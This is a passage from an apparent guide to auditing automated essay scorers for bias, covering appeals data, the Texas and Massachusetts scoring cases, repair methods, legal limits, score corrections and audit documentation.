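Appeals can reveal errors that sampling misses, because the people who ask for a review often know the candidate's work. Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers on its state school tests since December 2023. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. In 2026, human raters raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Of the raised scores, 58% had originally come from computers and 42% from people.

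Schools choose which answers to appeal, so these figures don't show that the engine is less accurate than people or that it got worse. The 58% would be meaningful only alongside the computer's share of all appealed answers. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the growth in requests to greater awareness among school districts.

If one group's candidates rarely appeal, the scorer may be treating them well, or they may not know that they can appeal. This is the main difficulty in using appeals to compare groups. An organisation should therefore compare the share of appeals that succeed in each group as well as the number of appeals. It should also rescore a random sample of essays from candidates who didn't appeal, partly because candidates whose scores are too high have no reason to appeal.

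Since December 2025, people in Texas have rescored the long written answers of students who are one point below the next performance level, without waiting for a request, according to Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The state could compare how often this raises scores in each group of students, and the result wouldn't depend on who asks for a rescore.

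The *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics recommends a formal audit when the complaint rate rises by 25%. This threshold works only for large groups, because small counts vary too much by chance. If a group normally makes 20 complaints per monitoring period, chance alone will produce 25 or more in about one period in six. For small groups, it is more useful to read the complaints than to count them.

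### The Massachusetts scoring error

In summer 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' essays didn't match their scores on the MCAS, the state's school tests. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, rescored three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another by two, and the third rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state education department (DESE) then found that AI had wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.19%), according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and DESE said the problem was resolved in early August, before families normally receive full score reports in the autumn.

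This scoring error has not been shown to involve group bias. The published figures don't break down the affected students by group, so they can't show whether any group lost more than another.

DESE said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That figure is doubtful, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. The dates also conflict. Crocker-Roberge said the teacher raised the problem in mid-July, within the state's period for reporting discrepancies, but Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) put that period at 6 to 11 August. The teacher may have used earlier data. Training material from Cognia (2025) describes early files that gave schools the score for each question. It also describes the release of about half the essays from grades 3 to 8.

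Massachusetts already had people checking some of the machine's scores. In grades 3 to 8, a machine scores essays first and people rescore 10% of them, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. A random 10% sample would have included about 140 of the essays with faulty scores. DESE attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue, which doesn't explain why human rescoring didn't catch them.

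Staff may have looked mainly at averages. Even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the average across 750,000 would have fallen by only about 0.01 points. The fault may also have affected a few batches that the sample barely covered, or occurred after the comparison with human scores. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% human scoring may not be enough. A larger sample would help only if someone investigated individual disagreements, such as a machine score of 0 for an essay that a person gave a 6. The organisation should therefore set a control limit for the number of large disagreements as well as for the averages.

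### When group data are missing

Many organisations don't know candidates' ethnicity, disability or even first language. The simplest remedy is a voluntary questionnaire, which the organisation should store separately from anything raters or the scorer can access. However, people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of a group answer, and their SMD is −0.05, while the SMD for the other 40% is −0.20. The group's true SMD is −0.11, beyond the 0.10 limit, but an audit of only those who answered would give −0.05. The organisation can look for signs of this problem by comparing the scores and countries of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

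Another option is a proxy, a guess at group membership from other information. Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics lists several, including a method that estimates ethnicity from surname and address. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and make the difference between them look smaller:

observed gap = true gap × (share of group A among people labelled A − share of group A among everyone else)

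Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates belong to group A. The proxy correctly labels 70 of them but also labels 45 other people as group A. Of the people it labels as group A, 61% belong to the group, as do 3% of the people it doesn't. A true gap of −0.15 would then appear as about −0.09, just inside the limit. The analyst would also need about three times as many essays to detect a given gap than with accurate labels.

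This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to scoring errors, which may not be true. For example, a surname method tends to miss people who have taken a spouse's surname from another culture, and these people may also write differently from the rest of their group. An organisation that uses a proxy should check it against the people who answered the questionnaire and publish the error rates. Comparing regions is usually even less accurate, because most regions contain a mix of groups.

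Privacy rules don't always prevent bias testing. The Virginia guidebook says the state's data law allows state agencies to use protected characteristics for this purpose, and asks them to restrict access to the data and limit how long they keep it. It also suggests differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that readers can learn very little about any one person. At a common setting (ε = 1, with each essay's scoring error capped at two standard deviations), the noise would raise the standard error of an SMD based on 50 essays from 0.10 to about 0.15. With 400 essays, it would rise only from 0.035 to 0.038. The organisation can avoid this loss of precision in its own monitoring by adding noise only to the results it publishes.

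An organisation that can't collect group data from candidates can instead recruit volunteers who agree to state their background and write benchmark essays. It can then use these essays to check whether a model update affects some groups more than others.

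## What should be done when bias is found?

Suppose the standardised mean difference (SMD) for group A in the invented English test falls to −0.20 in one test window, based on 80 human-scored essays. The testing organisation should confirm the finding, limit the harm, find the cause, repair the scorer, test it again and then correct the scores it has already issued. The order matters because the organisation may fix the wrong thing if it doesn't yet know the cause, and may have to correct old scores twice if it uses an untested scorer.

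### Confirming the bias and limiting the harm

With 80 essays the standard error is about 0.08, so the true SMD could be between about −0.05 and −0.35. The organisation first checks its formula and group labels, and whether stronger or weaker candidates than usual took the test. It then pays people to score the rest of the group's 800 essays, which cuts the standard error to 0.025. If the SMD settles at −0.15, and scores on the benchmark essays shifted on the day the language model company updated its model, the organisation has confirmed the bias and found a likely cause.

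Scores may be due before this work is finished. Delaying them by a few days does little damage if there turns out to be no bias, but a university that has rejected someone because of a biased score may not reconsider. It therefore makes sense to hold results on weaker evidence than would be needed to change the scorer permanently. The organisation could also go back to the previous version of the model, if the supplier still offers it, or have people score the essays.

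If people scored only group A's essays, that group would be taking a different examination, so people should score everyone's essays. With 10,000 candidates, one in ten of whom already has a human score, that means 9,000 more ratings. A licensing board with a single pass mark can save money by having people score only the essays of candidates close to it. This doesn't work well for an admission test, because universities set different minimums and most scores are close to one of them.

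Other components need different stopgaps. If a face check rejects too many genuine candidates, staff can confirm the identity of anyone it rejects. If a question is biased, the organisation can leave it out of everyone's score. Johnson and McCaffrey describe this as common practice once experts agree that the content is at fault, but they warn that it may not be possible in a test with few written questions. The invented test has only one essay, so leaving it out would mean not testing writing.

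### Finding the cause

An analyst can trace a bias in a feature-based scorer to particular features. Johnson and McCaffrey did this for the reading question on which their scorer favoured Asian pupils over American Indian and Alaska Native pupils by 0.22 points. For each pair of letters, they estimated the difference in how often the groups used it among pupils with the same true score, then multiplied that difference by the pair's weight in the scoring formula.

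Four of the five letter pairs that helped Asian pupils most came from words in the question, such as "two" and "persuasive". Asian pupils also used a wider range of pairs on average (127, compared with 82), and the formula tended to reward any extra pair. This effect alone accounted for about 0.07 of the 0.22 points. The analysis can't determine whether reusing the question's words deserves credit, so subject experts have to decide.

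The vendor in the invented case has no list of features to inspect, but it can edit essays one characteristic at a time to see which changes lower the new model's scores. If the old and new versions are both still available, it can also run them on the same essays.

### Repairs and what they cost

**Better training data** helps most when a group writes differently and the scorer was trained on too little of its writing. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 328 articles on algorithmic bias, with a focus on hiring. A developer can collect more answers from the group, duplicate existing ones from that group or discard answers from larger groups. Discarding answers works least well because it shrinks the training data.

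Some developers now try to fill the gap with AI-written essays. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small language model as an essay scorer on 10,875 essays by US pupils, 47% of them White. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays by pupils from one ethnic group and asked for new ones in the same style that would earn a given score. They then retrained the scorer with the new essays for every group except White pupils.

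On 2,000 other essays, the overall SMD fell from 0.15 to between −0.01 and 0.06, depending on which AI-written essays Badola and colleagues added. Agreement with human raters barely changed. The original scorer was too generous to every group by nearly the same amount, with SMDs from 0.14 to 0.17. The retrained scorers' SMDs were closer to zero but no closer to each other. The SMD for White pupils also fell, although the researchers had added no essays for them. Badola and colleagues present these results as a reduction in bias, but the extra essays seem to have corrected a general leniency and left the differences between groups unchanged or slightly larger.

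**Removing a feature** is simple and applies to everyone, but Hickman and colleagues found that it tends to make predictions less valid. Validity falls little if the feature contributed little. In 2019, a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the methods of HireVue, a US company that sells automated video interviews. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. It said that language analysis had improved so much that visual data added little to its predictions for most jobs.

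HireVue had good reason to remove facial analysis even without evidence of bias, and it did not say it had found any. A structured interview is meant to assess a candidate's answers, so scoring facial expressions adds irrelevant differences. The remaining features could still be biased, because the company went on analysing what people said, and Hickman and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition is less accurate for Black speakers and people with accents.

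**Stretching the scores** can help when an imperfect scorer has pulled the scores of strong and weak groups towards the average. The developer rescales all the machine scores so that their average and spread match those of human scores. ETS often did this with its earlier scorers. Johnson and McCaffrey show that, for an otherwise fair scorer, rescaling removes the SMD if the machine tracks the true score as closely as a single human rater does. However, rescaling also magnifies the errors in individual scores.

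**Reweighting errors** makes mistakes about one group count for more during training. If a group wrote 4% of the essays and each scoring error on those essays counts six times, the group has 20% of the influence on the scorer. Johnson recommends this when a model wrongly predicts low performance for a group such as rural pupils. The scorer will usually become a little less accurate for everyone else, and the group's average error may still not reach zero.

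### Constrained and penalised training

A developer can also build fairness into the goal of training. Ordinary training looks for the scorer with the smallest squared errors. Penalised training adds a charge for differences between groups:

minimise Σᵢ (Hᵢ − Sᵢ)² + λ Σ_g (β_g − β̄)²

The first sum is the prediction error, where Hᵢ is the human score for essay i and Sᵢ is the machine score. In the second sum, β_g is the extra amount that group g gets at the same true score, and β̄ is the average of these amounts across candidates. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to unfairness.

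If λ is zero, the result is the ordinary scorer. As λ rises, the developer gives up some accuracy for smaller gaps. As λ approaches infinity, the gaps in the training data shrink to zero, and the result is the same as that of constrained training, which searches only among scorers with no gap.

For a scorer that is a weighted sum of features, the trade-off between two groups has a simple form. Let k be the value of λ that halves the gap. Then

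remaining gap = original gap / (1 + λ/k)

and removing a share q of the gap costs q² of the accuracy that removing all of it would cost. For an original gap of −0.20:

| λ | Remaining gap | Share of the maximum accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0% |
| k | −0.10 | 25% |
| 3k | −0.05 | 56% |
| 9k | −0.02 | 81% |
| Infinity | 0 | 100% |

Removing the second half of the gap therefore reduces accuracy three times as much as removing the first half. A developer who can tolerate a gap of 0.05 can avoid nearly half of the accuracy loss that removing the whole gap would cause.

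Johnson and McCaffrey tried nine values of λ, from 1 to 100 million, on the question that favoured Asian pupils. The values are so large because the first sum covers about 16,000 answers and the second only seven ethnic groups. The typical gap stayed at about 0.11 standard deviations until λ reached 10,000, then fell sharply and was almost gone at 10 million. At λ = 1 million, which they thought a reasonable compromise, the scorer explained 60% of the variation in true human scores, compared with 62% before the repair.

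Two percentage points is a small loss for removing much of the bias. But the scorer was already poor, and Johnson and McCaffrey concluded that the best decision might be not to use automated scoring for this question, or to build a scorer on different features.

The method has also worked on better scorers. Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, applied a similar penalty to three high-stakes writing tests, which their companion report, *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019), identifies as TOEFL iBT, the GRE and Praxis Core, a test for future teachers. In each, a formula combined human ratings with features such as the rate of grammatical errors. A feature can relate to human scores differently in different groups, but a testing programme must normally use one formula for everyone. The penalty reduced the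 resulting differences between groups. Johnson and McCaffrey describe the reduction as substantial and the remaining accuracy as good.

Developers sometimes penalise differences in scores between groups. *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* describes a hiring test that does this while predicting cognitive ability from how people play games. The penalty pushes towards equal average scores, whatever the groups' real abilities. Hickman and colleagues point out that if a selection test is unbiased, reducing the differences between groups will generally create bias in its predictions. An employer might accept this bias to get a more diverse shortlist, but reducing the differences would not correct a measurement error.

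Developers measure the accuracy lost in a repair against human scores, so the measured loss can be misleading. If the raters are harsh towards a dialect, an automated scorer that stops copying them will match their scores less often and appear to have got worse. The organisation should have other experts rescore some of the disputed essays before it rejects a repair for losing too much accuracy.

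Penalised training is easiest with feature-based scorers. In 2023 Johnson and McCaffrey left extending constrained training to neural networks for future research, although Hickman and colleagues found that computer scientists had already built similar penalties into other kinds of model. The vendor in the invented case can't retrain the language model it rents, but it could combine the model's score with a few measured features in a small formula and train that with the penalty.

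Another option is to change the prompt. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, suggested that adding a few sample essays or an instruction to award more top marks might reduce ChatGPT's bias against Asian American pupils. This was an untested guess, and asking for more top marks could easily raise every group's scores and leave the gap unchanged.

### When repairing one gap opens another

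A repair that uses the same formula for everyone changes everyone's scores. Suppose the invented scorer gives a lot of weight to grammatical errors, and group A has an SMD of −0.15. The vendor reduces that weight and gives more to length. Group A's SMD improves to −0.03, but the SMD for speakers of another language, who write short, accurate essays, drops from 0.02 to −0.12. Auditors who checked only group A would conclude that the repair had worked.

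This happened on a smaller scale when Loukina and colleagues removed features from their speech scorer. The SMD for Japanese speakers improved, but the SMD for German speakers went from slightly positive to slightly negative. Replacing a scorer can also reverse a bias. The Hechinger Report contrasts ChatGPT's low scores for Asian American pupils with those of e-rater, an older ETS scorer that gave test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did.

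Including more groups in the penalty helps, but a small group can appear to have a gap that is due only to chance. With 50 essays, for example, that apparent gap might be −0.10. Constrained training would force it to zero, giving the group an undeserved advantage of about 0.10 in real use. A moderate penalty does less damage here than a strict constraint. Johnson also warns that correcting bias between groups can make the treatment of similar individuals less consistent.

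The organisation has to test the repaired scorer on every group, using the thresholds it set for the original audit and essays that were not used in the repair. Badola and colleagues chose the best version of each scorer on the same 2,000 essays that they used to report its results, which tends to make a scorer look better than it is. If a vendor tries ten repairs, it should use one set of essays to choose the best repair and another to confirm the result. Human scoring should continue until a version passes.

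### Which repairs does the law allow?

Under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out several methods that researchers use. Hickman and colleagues separate permitted methods from prohibited ones by whether a system needs information about a candidate's group when it scores that candidate.

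| Repair | Uses the candidate's group when scoring | Likely position in US hiring |
|---|---|---|
| More training data from a small group | No | Lawful |
| Removing a feature for everyone | No | Lawful |
| Constrained or penalised training | No, only during training | Probably lawful |
| A separate scorer for each group | Yes | Probably unlawful |
| Changing a group's features before scoring | Yes | Unlawful |
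| Extra points or a lower pass mark for a group | Yes | Unlawful |

The law is uncertain because the courts have not ruled on these uses. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission suggested in 2023 that employers adjust an algorithm during development to reduce differences in selection rates, but it removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. Some legal scholars think that separate scorers could be lawful, but Hickman and colleagues strongly disagree. First language isn't on the Act's list, but it is so closely tied to national origin that training one model per language would be a serious risk for an employer.

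Changing results after candidates have taken a test also carries legal risk. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because few Black and Hispanic candidates had scored high enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful without strong evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for discrimination. An employer that changes results because of the pass rates is therefore in a weak position, but it has a much better argument if it rescores every essay by the same rule because the machine scored them wrongly.

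The 1991 Act covers employment, so it doesn't directly govern the invented admission test. The Supreme Court restricted the use of race in university admissions in 2023. The testing organisation would also find it hard to tell universities that a score means the same thing for everyone if identical essays got different marks.

European law also forbids treating candidates differently because of characteristics such as race and sex, and Hickman and colleagues conclude that group-specific scoring is illegal there. But EU law allows some positive action. The EU's top court has accepted rules that prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, if the preference isn't automatic. India goes further, with a medical entrance exam that normally requires a score at the 50th percentile but only the 40th for candidates from several disadvantaged groups. These policies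 apply after people have been scored, so they widen access without fixing a biased scorer.

Disability is a partial exception in both the US and Europe, because the law can require an organisation to treat one person differently. If an automated speech scorer can't accurately score a candidate who stammers, using a human rater for that candidate is a normal accommodation.

### Correcting scores already issued

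Repairing a scorer doesn't correct the results candidates already have. If the invented organisation's scorer was faulty for two windows, it affected 1,600 group A candidates. In the earlier figures, correcting an SMD of −0.15 raised the pass rate from 48% to 54%, so nearly 100 of these candidates would have missed a university's minimum because of the fault.

The organisation should rescore every essay marked since the last benchmark run with normal results. If it runs the benchmark daily, it knows almost exactly when the bias began. Otherwise it may have to go back a whole window. It can't simply add 0.15 standard deviations to every group A score, because the machine may have marked one essay down heavily and another not at all. In a hiring test, such an adjustment could also be illegal.

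People should do the rescoring unless the repaired scorer has passed its test. In Texas, humans did all the rescoring that schools requested in spring 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). The raters in the invented case shouldn't see the old score or the candidate's first language. If staff can't rescore everything quickly, they should start with the candidates whose application deadlines are closest.

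The 2014 *Standards* call for corrected reports, labelled as corrections, to go to all known recipients who might still rely on a wrong score. For the invented test, the candidate needs the old and new scores, the reason for the change and a way to challenge it. The university needs both scores and the affected test dates, and the organisation should ask it to reopen any decision that the correction could change. The university doesn't need to know the candidate's first language. The organisation should also tell candidates whose scores stayed the same that it checked their scores, because news of the error will make them wonder whether theirs were wrong.

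Correcting scores is harder when candidates compete for a fixed number of places, because raising one person's score pushes others down the ranking. In July 2026 Publicjobs, Ireland's public-sector recruitment body, said an error that gave more than 12,500 applicants wrong scores and rankings "seemed avoidable" (The Irish Times, *Recruitment blunder ‘seemed avoidable’ and likely to damage reputation, Publicjobs says*, 2026). A candidate whose score is corrected after the job has been filled can't get that job, but the employer can offer them an interview for the next vacancy.

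### Should a released score go down?

Rescoring will lower some scores, including some in the group that the bias harmed. Suppose the bias harmed group A, and rescoring raises that group's average score by 0.15 standard deviations and leaves other groups' averages unchanged. If individual changes vary around their group's average change with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 35% of group A candidates and half of everyone else would get a lower score.

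If the organisation applied only the increases, as many people would want, group A's average in this example would rise by 0.25 standard deviations and the other groups' by 0.16. Group A would still be 0.06 behind where it should be relative to the other groups, and everyone's scores would be too high compared with those from other test dates. Having two or more people rescore each essay reduces both problems by making chance changes smaller.

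The argument for lowering scores is that a score that is too high is also wrong. Universities rely on it, and a better candidate can lose a place as a result. The *Standards* make no exception for errors in a candidate's favour. In a licensing examination, a mistaken pass can put patients or clients at risk.

The case against lowering scores is that candidates act on their results. Someone with a passing score may have accepted an offer, given up a job or missed the next test date because of the organisation's error. A second score isn't always more accurate than the first, especially when the difference is small. And if an appeal can lower a score, people may be afraid to appeal, especially those who know the system least.

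In 2006, the College Board, which owns the SAT, chose to protect candidates after scanning errors had lowered more than 4,000 scores from an October 2005 test and raised about 600. It corrected the low scores but did not reduce the high ones. Unexpected reductions can lead to complaints, as in India in 2026, when school-leavers said the national examination board had lowered their marks in a re-evaluation they had not asked for (Kerala Kaumudi's *CBSE Class 12 re-evaluation under scanner* (2026)).

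The arguments for lowering scores are strongest before release, when nobody has relied on them, so the organisation should apply every correction at that stage, whether it raises or lowers a score. Massachusetts caught its MCAS errors at about that stage, before most families had their full reports. After release, an admission test can reasonably let candidates keep a higher score if the difference is small, as long as universities know which test dates were affected. A licensing board has less freedom to do this, but if a corrected score falls below the pass mark, it could offer a free and prompt retest before taking a licence away. An organisation should publish its rule before anyone takes the test, so that it can't choose one after seeing which candidates would gain.

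## What should the written record of an audit and its remedy contain?

The staff who repaired the scorer and corrected the old scores in the invented case know which essays they tested, which repairs failed and why they chose the one they did, but some of them will have left by the time a university, an accreditor or a court asks. The written record should therefore allow an expert who had no part in the work to repeat the audit, see what the organisation changed and why, and find out where the scorer should not be used. *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (Rupp, 2026) similarly advises US state education departments that a vendor making a major change to a scoring model should supply enough documentation for a third party to replicate and review it.

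### The parts of the record

The record should first identify the system and its version. For a prompted scorer, this means the language model and its release date, the full prompt with its sample essays, the settings, and any rule that turns the model's output into a reported score or sends an essay to a person. A supplier can withdraw a model, as Sunkavalli found partway through a study, so these details may not be enough to repeat the scoring. The organisation should therefore also keep the machine's raw score for every test essay, so that an expert can repeat the analysis even if nobody can run the old scorer again.

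The record should then state the intended use and population, and the uses that the organisation rules out. The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) recommend describing how the system handles unusual answers, such as plagiarised or very creative ones and those from people with speech impairments. A scorer that nobody has tested on dictated essays shouldn't score them, and the record should include this restriction so that new employees know about it.

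The entry on data covers where the essays came from, who scored them and which ones the analyst left out. Omissions can hide a bias. Suppose an analyst drops every essay that the scorer marks as "low confidence", and this removes 8% of group A's essays but 2% of everyone else's. The audit would then leave out the essays on which group A is most likely to get a wrong score. The record should give the number of omitted essays for each group and list both the groups that the organisation tested and those it couldn't.

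The record should give the exact formula for each measure. Suppose human raters give a group an average of 3.000 and the machine gives it 2.925, with standard deviations of 0.8 for the human scores and 0.6 for the machine scores. Dividing the difference by the human standard deviation gives a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.09, which is inside the usual limit of 0.10. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation gives −0.11, which is outside it. If the record lists only "SMD" without the formula, another expert could reach the opposite verdict from the same essays.

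The record should also show when and why the organisation set its limits. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists the limits that testing companies use. As well as the usual ones for SMD and kappa, there is a limit on the spread of scores, which requires the human standard deviation to be between two-thirds and one and a half times the machine's. The paper also reports that the test publisher CTB tightened its limit for the overall SMD from 0.15 to 0.12, because a large overall gap makes it more likely that individual groups will exceed their own limits. Recording a reason like this lets outsiders assess it. A dated copy of the plan, held by someone outside the project, would show that the organisation didn't adjust its limits after seeing the results.

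After the results and their uncertainty, the record should state the decision, the name of the person who made it and any disagreement among the reviewers. It should describe the remedy in a separate entry, including how many repairs the vendor tried, because the best of ten attempts can look good by luck. It should end with the results after the repair, the remaining risks and the date or event that will prompt the next review.

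### A specimen for the invented scorer

In this example, the scorer was faulty in May and June, and people then rescored all 20,000 essays from those two test windows. The vendor used the May essays to build and compare its repairs. The testing organisation ran the old and repaired versions of the scorer on the June essays, which the vendor hadn't used.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Essay scorer 3.2 (faulty) and 3.3 (repaired); language model release of 4 May; prompt 17 with three sample essays |
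| Use and population | Essays by adults applying to universities, scored from 1 to 5, with human scores for one essay in ten |
| Do not use for | Other examinations, school pupils, dictated essays |
| Data | 10,000 essays from June, after removing 60 blank ones; two human scores for half of them |
| Groups tested | Ten first languages (three shown below), men and women |
| Groups not tested | People with dyslexia or other disabilities, because the organisation has too few records |
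| Limits, set on 2 April | SMD (pooled standard deviation) and difference at equal true score: whole 95% interval within ±0.10. Groups with under 200 essays count as unresolved. Weighted kappa: at least 0.70 |
| Remedy | A formula that combines the language model's score with four measured features, trained with a penalty for gaps between groups; best of three repairs |
| Decision | Research director approved version 3.3 on 20 July; one of three reviewers wanted more data on group D first |
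| Scores already issued | Human rescoring of all May and June essays; corrected reports sent on 24 July |
| Open risks | Too few essays from group D; possible prejudice shared by human raters; no test on new essay questions |
| Next review | After four more windows, or before any change to the language model or prompt |

The results, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

| Measure | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
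|---|---|---|
| SMD, group A (800 essays) | −0.15 (−0.20 to −0.10) | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.02) |
| SMD, group C (800 essays) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) |
| SMD, group D (50 essays) | −0.04 (−0.24 to 0.16) | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.14) |
| Difference at equal true score, group A | −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.07) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Difference at equal true score, group C | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.06) |
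| Weighted kappa, all essays | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Group A candidates who reach the most common university minimum | 48% | 53% (54% on human scores) |

The repair brought group A within the limits but slightly reduced agreement with human raters. It also moved group C's SMD from slightly positive to slightly negative, so the next repair has less room for error with that group.

Group D's SMD is within ±0.10 in both versions, so a table without intervals would make the group appear to have passed. Four more windows would bring the total to about 250 essays, enough to clear the group only if its true SMD is very close to zero. If it is −0.06, the organisation would need about 1,200 essays, which would take 24 windows to collect. Group D may therefore stay on the list of open risks for years, unless the organisation recruits volunteers to write more essays.

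### Technical manuals, model cards and automatic reports

Testing organisations already publish technical manuals, and AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014) include a chapter on supporting documentation. Wood and colleagues quote the requirements most relevant to automated scoring. A test developer should explain how it selects, trains and monitors human raters, and how it checks whether their scoring standards drift. Whoever is responsible for scoring should document the algorithm's accuracy. Under the *Standards*, a validity study that relies on expert judges should also report their qualifications and whether they reached their decisions independently.

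This makes a manual a good place to look for information on the quality of the human scores, on which nearly every audit of a scorer depends. It is less suited to recording a repair, because it normally describes the test as it now works. An organisation could replace a biased scorer, describe the new one accurately and never mention the old one. Candidates scored by the old one would then not learn of the bias from the manual.

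A model card is a much shorter document that accompanies a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. It covers the model's version, intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, and known limits. It also gives results for individual groups and for combinations of them, such as older women. A vendor could fill one in for the invented scorer within a few days, and a university could read it in a few minutes. But the format describes a model rather than an investigation, so it has no standard place to record who approved the model, which repairs failed or which scores the organisation had to correct.

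Software can produce the statistical part of the record. RSMTool is a free, open-source program from ETS that builds and evaluates scoring models and then writes its results into a web page. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, describe three kinds of analysis that help with a bias audit:

- It compares each feature across groups among people with the same human score, and plots the averages with 95% confidence intervals.
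- It calculates how strongly each feature relates to human scores once the effect of essay length is removed, which shows whether the feature mostly rewards long essays.
- It compares two versions of a scorer, for example with and without a particular feature, which is what an organisation needs after a repair.

Madnani and colleagues demonstrated the tool on public essays to which they had added invented first languages, because they couldn't share real candidates' details. In the sample report, the grammar feature was lower for the "Hindi" group at every score level, a pattern they said would call for an investigation if it appeared in real data. They also published the raw data and input files behind the report, so anyone could rerun the analysis. Few audit records go that far. An organisation with secure essays can't publish everything, but it could give an outside expert the same kinds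 of files under a confidentiality agreement.

The feature analyses don't help much with the invented scorer in its original form, because a prompted language model has no list of features. Comparing machine and human scores by group is still possible, since it needs only the scores. An automatic report saves the analyst from copying figures by hand and makes it harder to leave out a group with awkward results. The organisation still has to write down the intended use, the reasons for its limits and the decision.

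A sensible record would combine these formats. The organisation could keep the full specimen with an automatic report attached, put a summary in its technical manual and give universities a page modelled on the model card. All should carry the same version number, so readers can tell whether they describe the same scorer.

### What the test publishers' bodies ask for

The Association of Test Publishers (ATP) is the testing industry's trade body. The introduction to its *Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2022) discourages members from using systems with vaguely defined measures of harm or "insufficient documentation critical for third-party system audits". It also defines AI to exclude most software that follows predetermined rules, such as a program that applies an answer key. An organisation shouldn't use that distinction to decide what to document, since a fixed formula can also be biased.

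The guidelines that ATP wrote with the International Test Commission, an association that promotes good testing practice worldwide, are more specific. For automated scoring of essays and speech, the 2022 edition asks organisations to document:

- why they use automated scoring and how the system reflects the skills being tested
- how an answer passes through the system, and the limits of its design
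- the methods used to evaluate validity, reliability and fairness, with recommendations for appropriate use
- how they combine machine and human scores, and why
- how they review scoring during and after a test, with a written plan for errors.

Under the guidelines, both technical and non-technical readers should be able to understand this documentation. It should also report results by group, with allowance for small samples and differences in ability, which is more careful than a simple table of SMDs. But the guidelines for scoring essays and speech set no numerical limit for differences between groups, so an organisation that follows them would still have to decide for itself how large a bias is acceptable. One of these guidelines calls for AI-based systems to use "bias-free methods", a standard that no audit could confirm.

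The Association of Test Publishers (ATP) and the International Test Commission (ITC) issued version 1.1 of their voluntary guidelines on technology-based assessment in July 2025. According to ATP's *Welcome to the ITC/ATP Technology Based Assessment Guidelines (TBA) Committee*, it adds guidance on generative AI and its effects on fairness, security and validity. Vretta's *Making Sense of the Updated Technology-Based Assessment Guidelines* (2026) describes how staff at Ontario's testing agency, EQAO, compared each chapter with their own practices, then changed their statistical procedures and documented the changes. Vretta, a technology supplier, worked on that project and naturally presents it as a success. Still, a chapter-by-chapter comparison is a practical way to find gaps in a record.

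In 2026 ATP also published a report on applying the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ATP had earlier proposed a version of the framework for the testing industry and complained in *ATP at Odds with the National Institute of Standards and Technology* that NIST had done nothing with it. ATP members get the new report free, and everyone else must buy it. Proctorio's *What Assessment Organizations Can Learn from ATP's New AI Governance Report* summarises the report's advice as building in trust from the start, reviewing risks continuously, keeping people involved in important decisions, preparing for new forms of cheating and managing data well. Proctorio sells proctoring software, and one of its directors contributed to the report. Its summary names no measures, thresholds or required entries, so an organisation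 couldn't design an audit record from it.

Rupp's sample contract clauses are more useful for that purpose. They require a history of each AI component with release dates, a description of every change, the evidence for it and any known effect on comparisons between years. The vendor would also report the remaining risks after each major update, and record whether human reviewers kept, revised or removed each question that an AI tool flagged as biased, and why. Rupp presents the clauses as examples, advises states to consult a lawyer, and leaves blanks for the details that cause most arguments, such as the size of an acceptable disparity.

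### Two published examples

Smarter Balanced, a group of US states that share school tests, publishes a long technical report. Its fairness chapter, *Test Fairness*, defines bias and explains in detail how question writers should avoid it. For example, mathematics questions should use familiar school objects rather than kitchen appliances, because English learners may not know the names of household items. Reviewers check each question against one list for accessibility and another for bias and sensitivity, and it must meet every criterion on both before pupils see it in a field test.

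This is a clear account of intended use, population and procedure. A reader can disagree with a particular rule, which is a sign of good documentation. But a description of a review can't show how well the review works, so an auditor would also need to know how many questions the reviewers rejected and why, and how many approved questions later showed differential item functioning.

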